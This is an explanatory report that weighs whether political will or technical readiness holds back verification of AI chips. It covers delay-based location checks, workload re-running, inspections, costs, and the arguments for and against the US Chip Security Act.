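# Political will or technical readiness: which one holds back the verification of AI computing power

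## What compute verification is and how to tell which constraint binds

An AI chip is a processor, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), specialised for training or running large AI models. Compute verification means checking where AI chips are or what they are computing, using evidence that does not depend on the owner's word. A government might want this to enforce an export rule, since a chip sold legally in one country can end up in another, or to hold its own companies to a domestic law. Two rival states that had agreed to limit AI development would each want proof that the other was complying.

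Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to verify AI computing power, but governments have adopted few of them. One explanation is that the tools are ready but the people who would have to require or accept them are unwilling to do so. Another is that the tools would fail against anyone serious about cheating. People will achieve little by campaigning for a law that mandates tools that don't work, or by spending years engineering tools that nobody installs, so where effort should go depends on which explanation is right.

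### What makes AI chips countable

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for verifying compute because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The rest of the supply chain is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

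Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, the data-centre GPUs usually used as the yardstick, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of that size. One automatic classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, and that a state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried to conceal them.

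The chips can be counted, but the count is incomplete. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. It traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total. With further work, researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

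### Three questions

Fully verifying a country's AI computing power means finding out where its declared chips are, what they are computing, and whether it has any undeclared chips.

The simplest question is where the chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras behind. A remote alternative is delay-based location verification, which puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing the chip's signed reply.

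Knowing what the chips are computing is harder, because processors training a forbidden model look much like processors answering customers' queries. Checking what they are computing is called workload verification. One method is to re-run part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result.

Verification must also deal with undeclared capacity, meaning AI chips outside any register or monitored facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying difficulty as an asymmetry of proof, because a state can show inspectors a data centre but cannot show them that no others exist. If the total number of chips is known, the best available approach is to subtract every chip accounted for, which limits the possible size of a secret project. Tracking each new chip from the factory onwards also helps, because inspectors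 then need to search only for chips made before tracking began.

A method that solves one verification problem may not help with another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world as raw evidence of what the chips inside are doing, but undeclared chips are outside its scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would notice a missing declared chip with probability 0.9, a forbidden workload with probability 0.6 and a hidden data centre with probability 0.2. A rational violator would choose the hidden data centre, so the system would catch it with probability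 0.2, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores violators who might spread small violations across several gaps at once.

### Three settings

Arguments about compute verification often run together three settings that differ in who might cheat and who has to agree.

When a state tracks the chips it exports, it is usually trying to stop resellers or shell companies from diverting them, which means moving legally sold chips to destinations or users that the export rules forbid. A foreign government may be backing these companies. The exporting state needs no treaty because it can attach conditions to the sale. It mostly wants to know where the chips are, and even a tool that catches half the smuggling is useful.

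A state has still more leverage when it applies a domestic rule to companies, because it has courts, inspectors and fines, and the companies have lawful businesses to lose. Governments have so far made little use of this leverage. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures companies report.

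When rivals verify each other, the inspected party is a state that has the chips in its own buildings and may have intelligence services working to defeat the check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for opponents who would spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification and enforcement to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The inspected state also has reason to distrust its rival. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a state that installs a rival's verification chip cannot be sure what else the chip does.

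"The technology exists" can therefore be true for tracking exports but false for verifying a treaty. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms across several such settings and found that the ones most useful for verifying a treaty were also the least mature.

### What "political will" and "technical readiness" contain

In this debate, political will means that the parties whose consent is needed are willing to require or accept verification and bear its burdens. Scher and Thiergart define it as "committed support from key decision-makers". They assume it exists worldwide, on the scale of the American response to 9/11, so that they can study the tools in isolation. At least four different parties can withhold political will, so anyone asking whether it is the obstacle has to consider each party separately.

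A legislature can decline to pass a mandate, which is one state's legal requirement that companies build in or use a verification tool. A company can resist, and its cooperation may be hard to replace. Harack and colleagues observe that new functions on AI chips might require the active participation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei. A rival state can also refuse, and US legislation cannot compel China to agree. Finally, a government can pass the law and then fail to fund enforcement staff. Resistance also depends on the tool. Foreign buyers give up little by accepting a chip that reports its rough location, but a great deal by accepting one that a foreign authority can switch off. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since it would give one party leverage over everyone else's hardware.

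Technical readiness can also mean three different things. A tool is demonstrated when it has worked at least once, usually with everyone cooperating. It is deployable at scale when it could be installed on enough of the world's chips at a tolerable cost. It is trustworthy against a state when it keeps working even when a government with physical access to the chips tries to fool it.

These can lie years apart. Ansari's ratings use a four-step scale adapted from the technology readiness levels common in engineering:

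- currently deployable, where working prototypes or products exist (physical inspection of data centres);
- near-term, where engineering remains but no basic research (software that locates chips by signal delay);
- requires research and development, where the idea is plausible but has no working prototype (tamper-resistant meters on the chip that count its operations);
- speculative, where there is only a concept (training runs that start only after several governments have signed off cryptographically).

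A single rating can hide which opponent it assumes, however, and Ansari sometimes gives two. Software that recognises AI training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against people disguising their work. Location checks that rely on a chip's secret key raise the same problem. The H100 already has a key that it can use to sign an attestation, a statement about its identity or the software it runs. If a state extracted that key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably insecure against the most capable states.

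Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build state-proof hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Technical readiness also depends partly on how much access the inspected party will accept. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology, so a country that admits foreign inspectors and cameras doesn't need special chips to prove where its hardware is.

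### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome while the others stay as they are. To apply this definition, let *A* be the assurance a verification system provides, from 0 (violations are never discovered) to 1 (they are always discovered). Let *R* be technical readiness and *W* political will, each also scored from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured *R* or *W*, so the numbers below only illustrate how the models behave.

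In the simplest model, *R* is the assurance that existing tools would deliver if everyone allowed their full use, and *W* is the highest level of checking that the parties would tolerate. The system achieves whichever is smaller:

*A* = min(*R*, *W*)

If readiness *R* is 0.3 and political will *W* is 0.8, then *A* is 0.3. A political campaign that raises *W* to 1 leaves *A* at 0.3, but better tools that raise *R* to 0.5 also raise *A* to 0.5. With *W* at 0.8, readiness is the binding constraint until *R* passes 0.8, after which will becomes the constraint.

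A product fits some cases better. Let *R* now be the chance of catching a violation on a chip that the system covers, and *W* the share of chips whose owners accept coverage:

*A* = *R* × *W*

With the same starting values, *A* is 0.24. Raising *W* by 0.2 brings *A* to 0.30, and raising *R* by 0.2 brings it to 0.40. Both improvements help, but the same increase has more effect on the smaller factor, so the choice also depends on which factor is easier to raise. Multiplying the factors is a suitable model for many scattered smugglers, some of whom happen to hold covered chips. It overstates how well a system would work against one determined state, which would cheat using the uncovered chips.

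Both models treat *R* and *W* as independent, but they may not be. A government might refuse inspection because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. An army that depends on AI chips, for example, will not want an adversary to know where they all are. The refusal looks political, but a verification tool that revealed less would remove the reason for it.

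Suppose that will rises with readiness, so that *W* = 0.1 + 0.5*R*, and that *A* is again the smaller of the two. At *R* = 0.6, *W* and *A* are both 0.4, so will appears to bind. If engineers raise *R* to 0.9, *W* and *A* both rise to 0.55. Anyone who held will fixed would miss this effect and conclude that better tools are pointless. Because will changes with readiness, it is no longer possible to improve readiness "while the others stay as they are", and the useful question becomes which constraint can move first.

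*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this kind of dependence in a formal model of two countries that pause frontier AI. Cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, so cheaper monitoring can make an agreement worth keeping when it otherwise would not be. In Gan's numerical example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the values assumed in the example, but the mechanism does not require those values.

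### Two tests and three positions

Two hypothetical questions tell these cases apart. If a mandate were passed tomorrow, or rivals signed an agreement, would today's tools be good enough to verify compliance? If engineers finished perfect tools tomorrow, would governments and companies use them? "Perfect" must mean reliable, cheap and free of leaks, so that any remaining refusal comes from unwillingness to accept limits at all.

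| Would a mandate work with today's tools? | Would governments and companies use perfect tools? | What holds verification back |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Political will |
| No | Yes | Technical readiness |
| No | No | Both; removing either alone achieves nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Each falls a little short, or will depends on the tools |

A system can pass both tests, as in the last row, and still not exist. In the product model, if the goal is an assurance of 0.6 and both factors stand at 0.7, their product is only 0.49, but perfecting either factor would raise it to 0.7 and meet the goal.

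The answers can change with the setting and the question. Harack and colleagues conclude that, between states, rules on what data centres compute fail the first test because they cannot be verified today, though they could be after about five years of serious effort. This is not evidence that an American law on the location of exported chips would fail too.

There are three competing views on how to fill in the table. Advocates of an early mandate think the tools already exist or need only modest engineering, and that the missing piece is a law or treaty. Sceptics of the technology think a determined state could defeat today's tools, so a mandate would create false confidence. A third group thinks political will and technical readiness can't be separated, because governments accept what they can verify and engineers build what governments will fund.

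## The case that the tools exist and only a mandate is missing

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed computer chips, thinks the United States could already track the AI chips it exports. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he said the technology is readily available and much of it is already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where their exported AI chips are. The bill was still pending in the Senate in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

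Foster claims only that the technology for tracking chips' location is ready. He also wants chips that won't start without a valid licence, which Reuters described as harder to build. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027.

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location verification would need only a software update, that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want the method validated at global scale before a law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a tool at that scale without deploying it, and it dismisses calls for further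 study as a delay tactic.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes a more modest case. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found that software-only checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. It suggested that chip designers experiment first on the chips most at risk of diversion. Such a trial would offer a way out of the Catch-22 by producing evidence without committing every exporter. Two years later, an IAPS guide for policymakers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), listed the method among those that could be running in about a year. IAPS considers a check worth having if it makes evading the rules more expensive, even if cheating remains possible.

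### How delay-based location verification works

For tracking exports, these advocates mostly have in mind delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. GPS would seem the obvious alternative, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The delay-based method uses the chip's ordinary network connection and works in four steps:

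1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
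4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If *d* is the distance between server and chip, *c* the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond) and *RTT* the round-trip time, then

*d* ≤ *c* × *RTT* / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds (ms). Light could have covered 1,200 km in that time, so the chip is at most 600 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 ms, so the chip can't be in southern China. The reply doesn't show which country the chip is in, because much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra are also within 600 km of Singapore. That may not matter to an American official who wants to know whether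 the chip has gone to China.

Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, so a verifier who assumes they travelled by fibre can draw a smaller circle.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 75 km | 50 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 14 ms | 2,100 km | 1,400 km |

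The smaller circle is less safe because a cheater might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The risk grows if the verifier assumes typical internet speeds. A forum post, *AI compute governance*, works through a case in which a signal takes 0.03 ms per kilometre, so a 6 ms reply places the chip within 100 km. A smuggler with an unusually good connection could keep the chip farther away, up to the 900 km that the speed of light allows.

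Someone who controls the chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so added delay only makes the chip look farther away. Congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip takes to sign have the same effect. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a bad connection. The verifier can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply. If twenty replies take between 4 and 19 ms, the 4 ms reply sets the limit on the chip's distance. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must lie within the distance limit for each server.

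Landmarks also have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark server there could rule out China only if the chip's reply took less than about 0.9 ms, including signing time. Some claims about precision therefore look optimistic. CAIS Action Fund gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km), which under the strict formula requires a round trip of roughly half a millisecond. That might be achievable with a server in the same city. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters to expect a general, country-level location, which is enough for most of the argument for tracking exports.

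These calculations locate whatever machine holds the secret key, so they fail if someone has extracted the key from the chip. To avoid relying on a key, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by the physical peculiarities of its hardware. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

### From prototype to requirement

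The evidence that the method works on real AI chips is encouraging but limited. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, with landmark servers hosted on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. CAIS Action Fund cites working H100 prototypes. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also relies on H100 demonstrations. Neither Transformer nor the Action Fund gives the number of chips tested or the error measured. These reports show that the method has worked, presumably with a cooperative operator, but not how often it would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips with different owners and network connections.

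Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks its in-house AI chips, and others, across its data centres for security purposes. This is some evidence that tracking can work at large scale, but weaker evidence that it can resist cheating, because Google owns those data centres and has no reason to deceive itself.

Nvidia has also built something close to what Foster wants. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalls Nvidia representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and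 Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

Nvidia's software is optional, which helps explain why advocates want a mandate. A company that smuggles chips will not voluntarily install a program that reveals where they are. A missing report also means little when many honest customers haven't installed the program either. If every exported chip had to report, a chip that failed to report would stand out. IAPS recommends pairing location checks with a central register of chips, so that officials would know which reports to expect.

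Even then, a missing or slow reply would not prove smuggling. Avellar notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Fist argues that the checks would still help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, decide where to look. Suppose, as an invented example, that smugglers divert 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and none of the 2,000 can prove it is in the right country. Of the other 98,000, 10% also fail the check because they are in storage, offline or on slow connections. BIS then has a list of 11,800 suspicious chips, including all 2,000 diverted ones. An inspector picking chips at random from the list would find a diverted one about once in six attempts, compared with about once in 50 when picking from all exported chips.

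Supporters make a similar argument about spoofing. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need significant further research, but still considers them a powerful deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This reasoning is sound if faking each chip's location takes separate effort, but it would be much weaker if one software flaw let a smuggler fake them all.

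BIS itself has treated delay-based verification as a plausible option. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an authorisation for foreign data centres that required applicants to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and BIS named this method as one possible way to do it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed this data-centre programme in November 2026, along with the rest of a Biden-era rule that the government had already said it would not enforce.

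### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers alone would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting capacity in existing data centres, as the H100 demonstration did, might cost less.

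Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, a year of 500 servers would cost as much as 250 to 350 smuggled chips, and less than 3% of the $450 million that, according to Avellar, the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027. These sums leave out the cost of staff to investigate suspicious chips, but it is hard to argue that the checks themselves are unaffordable.

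*Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the most careful comparison of location checks. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study considered five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

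The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. The ranking therefore holds across many assumptions about costs and smuggling, though it still depends on the range the researchers chose.

Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, says CSET found that ping-based checks are the cheapest option, but the researchers compared cost-effectiveness, not cost alone. For example, if pings were to find 1,000 diverted chips for $5 million and inspections 3,000 for $30 million, pings would be more cost-effective, at 200 chips per million dollars against 100, but they would miss 2,000 chips that inspections would catch. A government with a small budget should start with pings, but one that cannot tolerate many missed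 chips will also need inspections.

CSET recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations". He expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Avellar suggests a similar system, in which pings give the first warning and anomalies lead to a video or on-site inspection.

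The case for an early mandate is fairly strong if the purpose is only to locate exported chips, because an independent study ranks the method above its alternatives and the cost is modest. But a mandate might not make every chip trackable. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the holders of those chips have no reason to install new software.

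Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip could sit in an approved Malaysian data centre and pass every check while a Chinese company rented its computing power over the internet. The BIS rule of November 2026 tries to address this by requiring licences for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. Officials can't use pings to determine whether a data centre is providing that computing.

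### Replacing unfinished technology with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, applies the argument to treaties between rival states. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart, who worked on its technical governance team, argues that states could start physical inspections, including checks for tampering, "almost immediately with current technology". MIRI's case doesn't depend on ping-based checks, because a rival state might be able to extract the chips' keys.

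Inspectors can check the racks in person, without relying on signed messages from the chips. A treaty could therefore begin with existing hardware, though better hardware would reduce the need for visits.

Access also helps with the harder question of what the chips are computing. MIRI suggests that data centres keep logs of their work and that verifiers re-run a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust. The fraction can be small. Suppose a state carries out a forbidden training run and falsifies the records for 100 blocks of work. If inspectors choose 2% of all blocks at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. If they choose 5%, it rises above 99%. The calculation assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it and that every chip's work appears in the logs. Counting the chips makes the second assumption plausible, since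 an uncounted chip could do forbidden work that never appears in the logs.

Other checks rely on physical signs of training. Large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips, so a treaty could limit the speed of those connections. Inspectors could also study sample workloads from a data centre to learn the power use and network traffic typical of permitted work, then watch for departures from that pattern. MIRI acknowledges that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against deliberate evasion, particularly as developers get better at training with less computing power or across several sites.

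In November 2025 MIRI researchers turned these ideas into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, and verifiers would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The drafters believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today, though they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say, more directly than most advocates, that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

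The draft's technical claim is a judgement, and no pair of rival states has tried the arrangement. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Harack and colleagues that verifying what data centres compute would take about five more years of work. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about access. Foreign inspectors can learn a great deal with today's tools if a state lets them examine its logs and re-run its work. But if the state keeps its code, model weights and training data secret, inspectors need methods that can check the work without revealing them, and many of those methods are unfinished.

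Even with generous access to declared data centres, inspectors could miss violations elsewhere. MIRI notes that close monitoring of large facilities gives cheaters a reason to spread a training run across many smaller ones. It recommends tracking chips more than buildings, but this would do little to find older chips that a government has already hidden.

MIRI's argument therefore depends on more political will than Foster's. Foster needs Congress to impose a duty on companies that want to export chips, while MIRI needs rival governments to accept limits on AI and admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive facilities. A government might be willing to do the first but not the second. MIRI itself calls for more research now, because it says this would make verification more secure and involve "less costly tradeoffs".

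## The case that the tools are not ready

Most of the evidence for today's verification tools comes from tests in which the chips' owners wanted the check to succeed. Sceptics doubt the tools would work across millions of chips, or against an owner trying to defeat them. Their doubts are weakest for tracking exported chips, stronger for checking what chips compute, and strongest for undeclared chips.

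### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers, opposes the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips.

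The claim that location checks are "infeasible" is hard to defend, given the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's own location software. Lawmakers have also tried to meet this objection with an amendment, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), that would require location checks only with technology that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That would protect companies from a demand they cannot meet, though it might also let officials settle for a weak check.

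"Untested" is a fairer complaint, and the limited trial that IAPS suggested would be one way to answer it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed government backdoors in encryption, doubts that tracking would catch smugglers. It points out that a cheater can easily fake the location a device reports or the one a verifier infers from the network's layout. It considers delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for pinpointing a location. Advocates of tracking can accept most of this, because delay-based checks don't rely on self-reported locations and only have to identify a country.

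In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-design company, describes a more specific trick. An operator could put a chip in a private data centre among machines that impersonate Google's servers. The chip would time its messages to those machines and wrongly calculate that it is a few milliseconds from Google. Best's remedy is to make the servers prove their identity cryptographically. The trick also depends on the chip measuring its own position. If a trusted server timed the exchange and the chip signed its reply, impersonating the server would not help, and the operator would have to obtain the chip's key instead.

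A state might manage that. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test equipment maker, raises a related problem with old hardware. Someone who recovered the secret identifiers from discarded processors could in theory pass off other processors as the originals. A chip register would therefore have to record when chips leave service as well as where they are while in use.

The Center also worries about security at home, because American companies, hospitals and military systems use the same chips that American firms export. A flaw in the tracking mechanism could reveal where sensitive computers are. If the mechanism could also disable chips, an attacker might use it to shut those computers down. The Center compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in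 the access mechanism a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would use the authenticated channel that Nvidia's chips already use for attestation, and that the software could neither read a customer's data nor control the chip. It adds that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", whereas a power to shut chips down remotely could. Burga is probably a little too reassuring, since any extra code can contain bugs. Still, a program that only signs a number gives an attacker much less to exploit than a remote off switch. The Center has better grounds for worrying about what might follow, because the Senate's version of the bill would also require officials to study ways of altering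 how illegally acquired chips function.

Some data centres have no internet connection, so a distant server cannot time their chips' replies. For these cases, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts on-site audits or certificates instead. Audits are a sound but less cost-effective substitute. Accepting a certificate from a company that controls the chips comes close to taking the owner's word, which verification is supposed to avoid. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida has developed another option, in which neighbouring systems ping each other to detect if one is removed. That might work without an outside connection, but an operator could defeat it by moving the whole group together.

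Both sides have money at stake, so neither is a disinterested judge of whether the technology works. ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned Congress that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". CAIS Action Fund answers that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. GeoComply, which sells location-verification technology, co-wrote a paper in February 2026 urging Congress to pass the bill. Six companies that track technology shipments endorsed it that June, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). In their letter, described in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, the companies predict that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive, the opposite of ITI's forecast.

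The bill's sponsors concede in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) that "no tool is foolproof". Imperfect tools may be good enough to catch smugglers, but they are much less acceptable when the suspect is a government that can take chips apart in its own laboratories.

### Six layers for checking what chips compute

Baker and colleagues set a demanding test for workload verification. A verifier must be able to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, without learning the owner's secrets, even if a government is trying to hide a violation. They identified six largely independent layers of verification from the literature and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could in principle be sufficient on its own if engineers and governments fully developed it.

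| Layer | What it observes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code, models and data the chip processes | The owner exploits a hardware flaw, or the supplier is untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | The most revealing links are hard to tap, and the data may be encrypted |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Readings are imprecise, so extra work can hide in the margin of error |
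| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | The state uses a small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Employees lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer systems | The state hides its activity well, or other countries can't check the findings |

Security features in the chip would give inspectors the clearest evidence of how it was used. The chip could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, and inspectors could check the record without taking the model away. But the chip would be in the suspect's own building, and the inspectors might not trust its manufacturer.

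Hardware security features have a mixed record. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken those in leading companies' products several times. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's protected computing technologies. Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and they rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

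Software updates can fix some chip flaws, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think it is possible but unlikely that existing features are secure enough.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap, for example, would record data passing between parts of a data centre. The links between individual chips are the most informative, but they are proprietary and very fast. Taps between servers would be easier to build but would miss whatever happens inside each server. Even these would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so they would have to sample the data or analyse it immediately. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had worked out how to confirm from this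 traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner had declared.

Analogue sensors are simpler, but their readings are hard to convert into an amount of computing. A chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job and how well programmers have adapted the software to the hardware. High power use shows that a chip is busy, but not whether it is doing useful work.

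The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because governments already use whistleblowers, interviews and spies to check compliance with other rules. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could limit a violation to a small group and watch its members closely, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers that such projects need. They therefore consider it unclear how reliable these methods would be.

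Redundancy helps because a cheater has to defeat several layers at once. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that inspectors would find a hidden data centre with probability 0.2. If a whistleblower programme would independently expose it with probability 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Layers can also reinforce each other, since a state that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need technicians, any of whom might report it.

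The calculation fails if one weakness defeats both layers. For example, inspectors might rerun a state's work on the same model of chip the state uses. A hidden malicious function in that chip could then corrupt both the original record and the check. Baker and colleagues suggest converting some of the code to run on different hardware, but this adds work and makes exact comparison harder.

### Rerunning a sample of declared work

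Rerunning declared work is a good example of a method that looks complete on paper but still has gaps. For a training run, it would go roughly like this:

1. The state declares its training code, its data and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive points in training.
2. Once the state can no longer alter these records, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
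3. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair onto a separate group of computers and runs the declared code on the declared data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint, allowing for small differences.
5. Further tests look for signs that the state forged the records.
6. The verifier leaves with the verdict and nothing else.

Both sides have to trust the computers in step 3. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate them, while the inspected state controls the surrounding room and checks everything that leaves it. A state could then open its most valuable models to testing without handing over a copy.

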